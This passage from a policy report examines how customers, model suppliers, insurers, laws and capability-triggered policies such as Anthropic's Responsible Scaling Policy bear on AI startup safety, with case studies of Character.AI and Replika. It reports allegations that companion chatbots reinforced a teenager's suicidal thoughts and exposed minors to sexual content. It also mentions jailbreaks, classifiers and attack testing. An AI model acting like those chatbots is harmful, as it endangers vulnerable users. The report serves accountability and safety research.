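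But in both cases outsiders found the problem first. PIRG published its results before OpenAI suspended FoloToy, and The Washington Post wrote about the Phillips chatbot before OpenAI suspended Delphi. A supplier may be able to see the text that passes through its model, but it can't always tell from the text that the user is a child with a toy. Suppliers may also suspend many other customers without the news reporting it, so these cases can't show how often suppliers act unprompted.

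Suppliers also cut companies off for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, which makes coding software, with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf was past the early stage, but a smaller company would have had even less time to recover. This risk gives startups a reason to prepare to switch models quickly, which also makes a safety suspension less effective. Delphi or FoloToy could have moved to an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen and run it without any use restrictions.

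### Insurers are excluding AI risks

Some supporters of the market view expect insurance to improve safety because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a good reason to ask about testing before it sells a policy. Until recently, many ordinary business policies covered AI accidents because they didn't mention AI. Insurers are now adding exclusions for AI, and they have no reason to inspect risks they don't cover.

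In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published its exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover under general liability policies for injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes defamation (Insurance Journal, 2026). It could leave a startup without cover if its chatbot gave dangerous advice, but wouldn't affect a startup whose scan reader wasn't generative.

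Software companies usually depend more on technology errors and omissions insurance, which pays when a product fails and costs a customer money. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, reports that some insurers no longer cover faulty AI output under these policies, while others have added wording that covers specified AI risks. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for some types of policy, including errors and omissions. It also excludes claims about a company's AI policies and procedures, so a startup would have no cover for poorly written safety rules.

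State regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI damage from their policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites reporting that regulators approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to do so in general liability policies. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A single insurer that files the same wording in 40 states could account for 40 of those records, and it might not put the exclusion in every policy it sells.

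AI exclusions in insurance policies could still affect safety indirectly. Large customers often require suppliers to carry insurance, so a startup without AI cover might lose a sale and then look for an insurer that covers AI but requires tests. A startup that sells to consumers would face less of this pressure. If it had little cash, an injured customer would be worse off than if the startup had been insured.

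### AIUC-1 and insurance tied to testing

New policies are starting to fill the gap for small businesses. HSB has announced one for small to midsized businesses that covers lawsuits over a company's use of AI (IA Magazine, *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*). In November 2026, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized companies that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). A month earlier, Harbor, a San Francisco startup with $10 million in funding, had entered the market for managing agents' risks (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*). Fenwick says AI-specific insurance is at an early stage and not yet widely adopted.

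Insurers have trouble pricing these risks. Li, an actuary, points out that an agent may behave differently when it repeats a task and often leaves too thin a record to show what went wrong. Testing can partly make up for the lack of past claims, which are few because the products are so new.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that came out of stealth in July 2025, combines testing with insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements covering areas such as security, human oversight and unsafe output. A certified company can get insurance for its AI agent, but needs an annual audit and quarterly tests to keep its certificate. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take particular safety steps to become certified. AIUC-1 comes closer than SOC 2 or ISO 42001 to checking what the AI does. According to LRQA, which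 offers AI assessments, a certified company's agents undergo thousands of simulated attacks every quarter.

The certification is less independent than Stan (2026) suggests in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, which calls it independently verified. Zeltser explains that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It earns money when companies pass. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took payment from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. How much this discourages lax certification depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, since the cover for Lovable's customers comes through Lloyd's of London.

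The company seeking certification also chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to put forward. It could certify a cautious customer-service agent and leave out a riskier one. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society, the two areas closest to public harm. A buyer would need to read what the testers did in those areas rather than rely on the certificate.

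Most of the companies known to have adopted AIUC-1 are much larger than an ordinary startup. LRQA lists UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs among the early adopters. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced its certificate after raising $500 million, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Lovable, whose software lets people without technical training build apps, followed in August 2026, and Stan reports that the company was trying to satisfy procurement teams. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, had agreed to show AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry, where buyers can look up companies. The alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, for a lesser-known seller of sales-coaching software, suggests that smaller companies may be interested too. These sources don't show how many applicants failed, or how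 many fixed a dangerous fault to pass.

### Which laws apply to small companies

The best-known new AI laws in the United States cover almost no startups, but privacy and consumer-protection laws, most of them older, often apply to companies with only a few employees.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it means for a small company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Nothing, unless it trains a frontier model |
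| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices | Duties from December 2027 or August 2028, with some relief |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Duties since January 2026, whatever its size |
| GDPR | Companies that handle personal data of people in the EU | Duties now, with a few exceptions for small firms |
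| HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Health providers, health insurers and companies that handle records for them | Duties now if it works for one of them |
| US consumer-protection law | Nearly all businesses | It must not deceive its customers |

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, which would cost about $139 million at the chip speed and rental price used above for SB 1047, or nearly 28 ordinary seed rounds. These developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework. A rich laboratory with a powerful model and no sales therefore has some duties, which partly answers the objection to exempting companies by revenue alone.

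New York's legislature originally based the RAISE Act's coverage on how much a developer had spent on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, including the same revenue threshold. It was due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws follow the proportion view closely, and neither applies to a startup that only rents its model.

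California's SB 243 applies to companies based on what they sell. A company that offers a companion chatbot must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable user might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Users injured by a violation can sue. A startup with four employees has the same basic duties under the law as OpenAI, because a small company's chatbot can harm a lonely teenager as much as a large company's can.

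### Relief and delay in the EU

The EU AI Act's requirements also depend on what a product does. A startup that sells software for screening job applicants will have to manage risks, keep technical records and provide for human oversight, however small it is. But the Act lets small companies use simpler documents and gives them priority access to sandboxes, where they can test products under a regulator's supervision.

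The EU AI Act also limits fines for small companies. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a small company, the limit is whichever is lower, so a startup with €2 million in sales would owe at most €60,000. Read literally, the limit for a startup without any sales is zero, although regulators could still order it to withdraw the product. GDPR has no such reduction. According to deepdelver, the maximum GDPR fine is €20 million or 4% of annual sales, whichever is higher, so the startup with €2 million in sales could in theory be fined over 300 times more for misusing applicants' data than for failing to manage the software's risks. Regulators have to keep GDPR fines proportionate, so a tiny company is very unlikely to get the maximum.

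The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. That July, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A startup selling AI for hiring that raised enough money that month to last 18 months could spend nearly all of it before the rules applied. Deng and colleagues recommend using companies' expectation of future rules to get them to build up their safety work. The delay may weaken that effect, but it may also save small companies from preparing for unfinished technical standards.

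### What compliance costs, and who did the sums

Most estimates of these costs come from people with a stake in the result. The European Commission, which had proposed the AI Act, commissioned one from a team led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). The team estimated in 2021 that a company with no existing quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,400 a year maintaining it. For a ten-person startup that spends €200,000 a month, the set-up alone would use roughly one to one and a half months of runway.

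That year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation is partly funded by technology companies, put the cost at up to €400,000 for a company with €10 million in sales and one high-risk product. CEPS researchers objected that this figure assumed the company was starting from nothing, although many companies already have such systems for other reasons. The objection is weaker for a seed-stage startup, which may well have none. Both estimates predate the final Act and its relief for small companies, and neither was based on what startups had actually spent.

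deepdelver offers a rare figure from a customer, although an anonymous one with a grievance. Delve advertised that a company could become compliant with ten hours of work, but each employee needed about two hours for individual tasks. A company of ten would spend 20 hours on those tasks before anyone had corrected a policy. The lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government argue that adding safeguards to a finished product costs far more than building them in from the start. That is plausible for choices about data and design, but they give no figures either. Companies that track their own hours and bills could settle much of this argument, but few seem to have published them.

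### Safety claims and consumer law

A startup can be sued under consumer-protection law over its safety promises. On 23 November 2026 Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX and related companies over the chatbot Grok, alleging that they had misled users about how safe it was. Robinson (2026) explains in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* that Virginia relies on misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also argues that some of Grok's design choices were unconscionable. A state could make the same argument about misleading users against a startup whose website claims tests that it never ran, such as the fictional penetration test on the security page that deepdelver describes.

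This makes publishing false AI principles riskier than most founders probably realise. It may also encourage them to promise less, because a startup that says nothing about safety is harder to sue for deception than one that tests its product and exaggerates the results. Legal claims based on concealment or product design, like those against SpaceX, would reduce this problem if courts accept them. State attorneys general also have limited staff, so they may reasonably start with products that have millions of users.

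### How the four compare

| | Which startups it reaches | What it inspects | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Those that sell to businesses | Mostly data security and management, occasionally the AI's behaviour | Before a sale |
| Model suppliers | Those that rent a model | Requests and answers, and problems that others report | Filters act before harm, while known suspensions mostly followed complaints or publicity |
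| Insurers | Those that want cover or need it to win a contract | Application forms and, for AIUC-1, tests of the agent | Before selling a policy, then after a claim |
| Law | All of them, though many AI rules exempt small or weak developers | Use of data, public claims and specific risky products | Mostly after harm, but before sale for medical devices and, later, other high-risk AI in the EU |

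A startup's business model largely determines how many of these outside requirements it faces. A startup that sells hospitals a product built on an OpenAI model may have to satisfy a procurement team, OpenAI, an insurer and health-privacy law before its first sale. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers and sells a companion app to the public has no procurement team to satisfy and no model supplier that can suspend it, and it may never buy insurance. California's chatbot law would apply to it, but nobody has to approve the app before teenagers can download it.

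## Companies that promised safeguards in step with capability

A few companies that train their own models have promised to strengthen their safeguards as the models become more dangerous. A rule of this kind that a company sets for itself is a capability-triggered policy. It applies the proportion view within a single company, because the company's duties grow with its models' capabilities. Anthropic published such a policy in 2023, and Magic, a much smaller company, did so in 2024. Inflection made a less detailed promise, and most of the people who made it then left the company.

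### How a capability-triggered policy works

The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for that ability, beyond which its existing safeguards would no longer be enough, and tests new models against it. It also states in advance which safeguards must be in place before it trains the model further or releases it. If it chose them only after the model was finished, customers would be waiting, and it might settle for the safeguards it already had.

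*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is an essay by one of the people who developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It explains that the rule was meant to pressure the company's own staff. If they can't train the next model until a safeguard exists, they have a strong reason to build it quickly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage.

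If a new model answers most of the test questions about dangerous biology correctly, Anthropic can no longer rule out that a student could use it to grow a pathogen, though the result doesn't prove it. Anthropic then applies protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate AI systems called classifiers read requests and answers and block dangerous ones, with exemptions for trusted users such as vetted biologists. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards, and guards the model's weights against theft.

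Testing has turned out to be the hardest part. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough, it said, to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic says it has applied the safeguards as a precaution in doubtful cases.

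### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was about two and a half years old. It had already raised a Series C round, so it was past the early stage. After several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the main promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

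| Revision | What Anthropic added | What it loosened or dropped | Its reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and reports on models' abilities and safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| March 2025 | A threshold for helping moderately well-funded state weapons programmes | A promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
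| May 2025 | Nothing | Protection of weights against sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal them, and jailbreaks were a likelier route to misuse |
| February 2026 | Regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals and, in some cases, outside review | The unconditional promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards | If one company paused, less careful rivals might take the lead |
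| July 2026 | A duty to disclose that it has redacted a public report | Part of the definition of the AI research threshold, and full access to risk reports for all staff with regular clearance | The old definition could count cases in which progress wasn't speeding up, and some information was too sensitive |

The ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence that this kind of policy can work. Anthropic described them in 2023 and activated them about 20 months later, in May 2025, so it had set the threshold well before any of its models came close to it. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers and that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own.

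But Anthropic made two of the changes in the table within about two months of activating ASL-3. The change on insiders took effect on 14 May, the same month as the safeguards. Anthropic's reasons for it are plausible, since a jailbreak could give thousands of people access to dangerous answers, while very few employees could steal a model. But a company that couldn't meet the original standard in time would give similar reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that happened here.

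Anthropic has published some of its own lapses. It says in its log of revisions (2026) that one round of tests in the policy's first year finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It concluded that they posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but Anthropic responded to it by doubling the time allowed.

### What changed in February 2026

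The early policy left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, because nobody knew what such models would be like. As Anthropic got closer to those levels, it decided it might not be able to build the safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights against the most capable states, which described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". It also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of proving that a model had crossed a threshold.

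Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Instead, it split the policy in two. One part sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions. The other recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow on its own.

The policy still includes promises to delay, but they depend on competitors' progress and safeguards. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, Anthropic must match their safeguards before continuing.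 Neither promise applies in the more likely case, where several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives the change qualified support. It says honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It adds that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

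This revision is close to what supporters of the law view would predict. A company with unusually committed founders and a lot of money kept an unconditional promise while that was manageable, then replaced it when the next stage looked too demanding to handle alone. The founder view can explain why Anthropic announced the change openly and added outside review.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also tried to protect its purpose through its ownership structure. When it described the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trust had five members with no financial stake in the company. It held a special class of shares that let it choose a growing number of directors, rising to a majority within four years. This is more power than most ethics boards have, because directors can replace the chief executive. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers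 without its consent.

The trust has less say over individual models. The chief executive and a senior employee called the responsible scaling officer approve each risk report and decide whether Anthropic goes ahead with the model. They then inform the board and the trust. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the trust couldn't have vetoed the February rewrite under this rule.

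Anthropic gave the trust more authority in April 2026. The trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Under the current policy, the trust and the board must both approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. That argument is the easiest excuse for a company under commercial pressure. The trust is not publicly known to have refused approval. If it did, Anthropic's staff and investors could still threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

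### Whether a test ever delayed a release

Anthropic's clearest delay was unrelated to any threshold in its policy. In February 2026 it had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Staff spent 24 hours checking it for dangerous behaviour before Anthropic allowed wide internal use on 24 February, the day the rewritten policy took effect. In April Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations for cyber defence, but not to the public.

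In the model's system card, Anthropic says that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no separate threshold for cyberattacks by users. Testing delayed the release, but the company acted on its own judgement. This suggests that a list of dangers written in advance can miss one that matters, and that people who care about safety may act without a rule. It is poor evidence that the policy would have made them act if they had been reluctant.

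In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It limited Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the Mythos delay to answer critics that October. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he listed nine safety decisions that had hurt the company commercially and estimated that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it. If his account is right, Anthropic gave up commercial advantage for safety, but he chose the list himself and nobody outside the company can calculate the lost sales.

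The release also led to a complaint about the timing of Anthropic's risk discussion. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones. It did so on 7 April. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos when…* argues that this was late because some partners had received the model well before then. Anthropic could reply that giving a model to a few partners isn't public deployment. The post anticipates a similar defence and calls the distinction unprincipled, since Anthropic treats some restricted releases as public.

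An earlier delay is more relevant to startups. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, when it had just raised its Series B, and by its own account chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November and took the market Claude might have had. Anthropic had no scaling policy at the time, so its founders again relied on their own judgement in holding the model back.

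### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. One way to meet it is for the pace of progress to double, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would produce two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

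Anthropic changed this definition on 8 July 2026. The threshold is no longer met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is making research much faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which this case would not be.

METR then examined the evidence with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. In the policy's example, this would be a yearly gain of about 76 times instead of 81. Most of the researchers involved at both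 organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had said in its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that this model didn't meet it. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as the newest (Anthropic, 2026).

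Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and better internal testing for jailbreaks. It doesn't by itself oblige the company to stop. At least some safeguards arrived before the threshold. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished the jailbreak-testing goal on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of schedule.

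Outsiders can check only part of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment of evidence it isn't allowed to show them.

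### Magic's coding test

Magic more closely resembles the startups that most of the evidence covers. According to Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, Steinberger started the company in 2022 to automate software engineering and thought it needed to train its own large models. Magic published its *AGI Readiness Policy* in July 2024, five months after its Series B, so it still counted as early-stage.

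If a Magic model scored more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, the company would have to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. A strong result on Magic's private coding tests, compared with the best public models, would have the same effect. The dangerous-capability tests were to cover cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and possibly biological weapons. If they weren't ready when a model met either condition, Magic would halt development until they were.

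A coding benchmark is a practical trigger for a small team because an engineer can run it cheaply, while testing whether a model helps people make weapons takes specialists. But coding skill is only a rough sign of danger, since a model could be poor at programming and good at chemistry. Magic also left many details of its safeguards until after the trigger, which weakens the main advantage of deciding in advance.

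Magic doesn't appear to have published any results from the promised tests. Its models may never have reached the score that triggered them, or it may have run the tests privately, since the policy required regular reports to its board but not to the public. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its open-weight R1 model scored about 66% on LiveCodeBench. The benchmark's problems change over time, so R1's score isn't strictly comparable with Magic's trigger score, but a Magic model that kept up with free competitors would probably have reached the trigger. Without Magic's own scores, outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise.

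### What became of Inflection's promises

Inflection changed its strategy after promising safeguards, which makes it a test of whether such promises last. It signed the White House commitments in July 2023, when it was about a year old and building a chatbot called Pi. The following March, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses, and late in 2024 its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch that it was no longer trying to build the next generation of frontier models.

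The July commitments covered only models beyond the frontier, so they required almost nothing more of Inflection once it stopped trying to build such models. Microsoft had signed the same commitments and may have taken on some of the responsibility along with Inflection's staff, but nobody had a duty to keep testing Pi.

Under its new managers, Inflection made a further promise in May 2024, two months after the departures, by signing the Seoul commitments, which called for a published safety framework by February 2025. In March 2025, METR's list of companies with such policies had 12 names, including Magic but not Inflection. Inflection may have seen little point in writing a framework after giving up frontier models, though it already knew about the departures when it signed.

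### Newly founded laboratories

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two others in June 2024. Their launch statement promised to develop AI as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of capability. They planned to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and argued that this would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

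The statement sets no threshold or test and names no safeguard, so it isn't a capability-triggered policy, and an outsider couldn't show that the company had broken it. Its most concrete part was the plan to release no products before superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it could do. Gradual release may be safer, but it would also end the protection from commercial pressure that the founders had relied on.

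Thinking Machines Lab was a little more specific when it introduced itself in February 2025. It said it would prevent misuse of its models while leaving users as much freedom as possible, share its methods for building safe systems, and help outside researchers by publishing code and data. Outsiders could check whether it had published code, but the company didn't say in the announcement what would make it hold back a model.

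METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* offers companies like these a template. A company runs only low-cost tests while its models are well behind the best. Once its models pass a threshold of general capability, the company must test thoroughly for particular dangers and add safeguards that depend on the results. Magic's policy works in much the same way. A company could adopt such a policy before training any models, when its founders would have no launch to delay.

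### Why these companies say little about ordinary startups

Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees when it announced in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion. The hypothetical ten-person company with $3 million in the bank has about as many people to do safety work but less than half a percent of the money. Safe Superintelligence also had no product launch that safety work could delay.

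In August 2024, Magic had only 23 employees but 8,000 advanced AI chips. At $2 an hour each, running them would cost nearly $12 million a month, almost 60 times the hypothetical company's total monthly spending. A company with that budget can pay for specialist tests. If Magic published no results despite having money and a written policy, a startup with neither is unlikely to publish any.

These companies also chose to make safety part of how they present themselves to staff and investors, so they are likely to be more careful than average. Their thresholds also concern dangers that mostly come from the strongest models. A startup that rents its model for a tutoring app will never reach a biological weapons threshold before its supplier does. It could use the same method with different triggers, such as letting children sign up or connecting its agent to customers' bank accounts, and decide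 beforehand what it must test by then. Such a rule would be easy to write, but the founder would have to keep to it under pressure to launch on time.

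## When safeguards arrived at small companies whose products caused harm

The best-known cases of harm at small AI companies don't fit the proportion view well. Its supporters expect small companies to do little harm and to add safeguards as they grow. Character.AI had about 130 employees and 20 million monthly users in 2024, the year a mother first sued it over her child's death. Luka ran its companion chatbot, Replika, for more than five years without checking users' ages. Both companies added their main protections for children after outsiders stepped in. Two makers of coding tools responded faster, and a few small companies held a product back before it was known to have hurt anyone.

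The companies that caused harm had few employees for the number of people they reached, which makes them a useful test. None of them resembles a four-person seed-stage startup, however.

### Character.AI before the first lawsuit

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in 2021. Their product opened to the public in September 2022 and lets people talk to user-created AI characters, including video-game heroes, celebrities and supposed therapists. In 2023 the company raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in a Series A round led by Andreessen Horowitz, so it still counted as early-stage. By August 2024 it had roughly one employee for every 150,000 monthly users.

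Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The company said it was heartbroken by his death but argued in court that the US constitution protected the chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, without deciding whether the chatbots had contributed to his death.

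How much the company knew before the lawsuit is disputed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general later alleged that the company had marketed the product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". No court has ruled on the allegation. The lawsuit came 25 months after launch and is the first warning about a child's death that the company is known to have received.

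Character.AI announced new protections the day after Garcia filed her suit. They included changes to make sensitive answers to minors less likely, a clearer reminder that the characters weren't real people, and a notice after an hour of use. It had also recently added a pop-up that pointed users to a crisis line if they mentioned suicide. Two families in Texas sued in December 2024, and within days the company announced a separate model for under-18s, though it still didn't limit how long teenagers could talk to the characters.

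### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI made a much bigger commercial sacrifice on 29 October 2025, a year after the first lawsuit. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Character.AI said minors made up less than 10% of its users, but it was giving up an audience it had spent three years building.

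Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits. The timing supports this, since California had passed its companion-chatbot law that month and two US senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. The company may also have had undisclosed reasons, but it had allowed such chats for 37 months before the pressure reached this level.

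Character.AI adopted the ban, its strictest rule for children, when it was doing less ambitious research than before. Google had rehired both founders in August 2024, and the company had switched from training its own models to adapting open-weight ones. This timing doesn't fit the idea that safeguards grow in step with a company's technical ability. The founder view doesn't explain the ban well either, since new managers imposed it.

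Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would verify ages, though child-safety advocates praised the ban. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Berkeley bioethicist Jodi Halpern warned that some young people might be at risk of self-harm or suicide if they lost an AI companion too quickly. An age limit at launch would have avoided this danger by keeping teenagers from using the companions at all.

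The later safeguards affected adults too. In May 2026, 404 Media described users' complaints about new content filters and what it called invasive age verification. Users also complained about advertising and a new model that one of them found "lobotomized", so it is hard to tell how many people left because of the safety measures alone.

### Settlements and bankruptcy

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms weren't immediately available. The agreements ended the cases before a jury could decide what had caused the children's injuries and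 deaths.

The lawsuits from states continued. In a complaint that January, the Kentucky Attorney General alleged that the product encouraged suicide and exposed minors to sexual conduct. The company's bankruptcy may prevent a court from ever ruling on these allegations.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But the company's accounts suggest that it would have been in trouble even without lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays 404 Media's figures from a court declaration, which put spending on computing at $10 million a month in 2025. Total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Computing alone therefore cost nearly twice the company's best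 monthly revenue, so its failure is poor evidence that protecting children bankrupts a startup.

The bankruptcy also put the safeguards at risk. Forty attorneys general told the court that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The court approved rules for the sale on 4 November. The company had already said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer.

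Three weeks later, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (Bell, 2026) reported that attorneys general were opposing the sale of users' chat histories, which they said included explicit conversations with children. A startup that collects intimate data may go out of business before it can keep its promises about that data.

### Replika and the Italian regulator

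Luka, a San Francisco startup, launched the chatbot Replika in 2017. Users can set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and Luka marketed it as a way to improve their mood. Replika had about 2 million users in early 2023, including roughly 250,000 who paid.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, intervened on 2 February 2023. Its order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cites journalists' tests of the app and app store reviews that complained about sexual content. The order doesn't date the reviews, so it is unclear how long Luka had been getting such warnings. The Garante confirmed that the sign-up page asked only for a name, an email address and gender. Users who told the chatbot they were children could keep talking to it.

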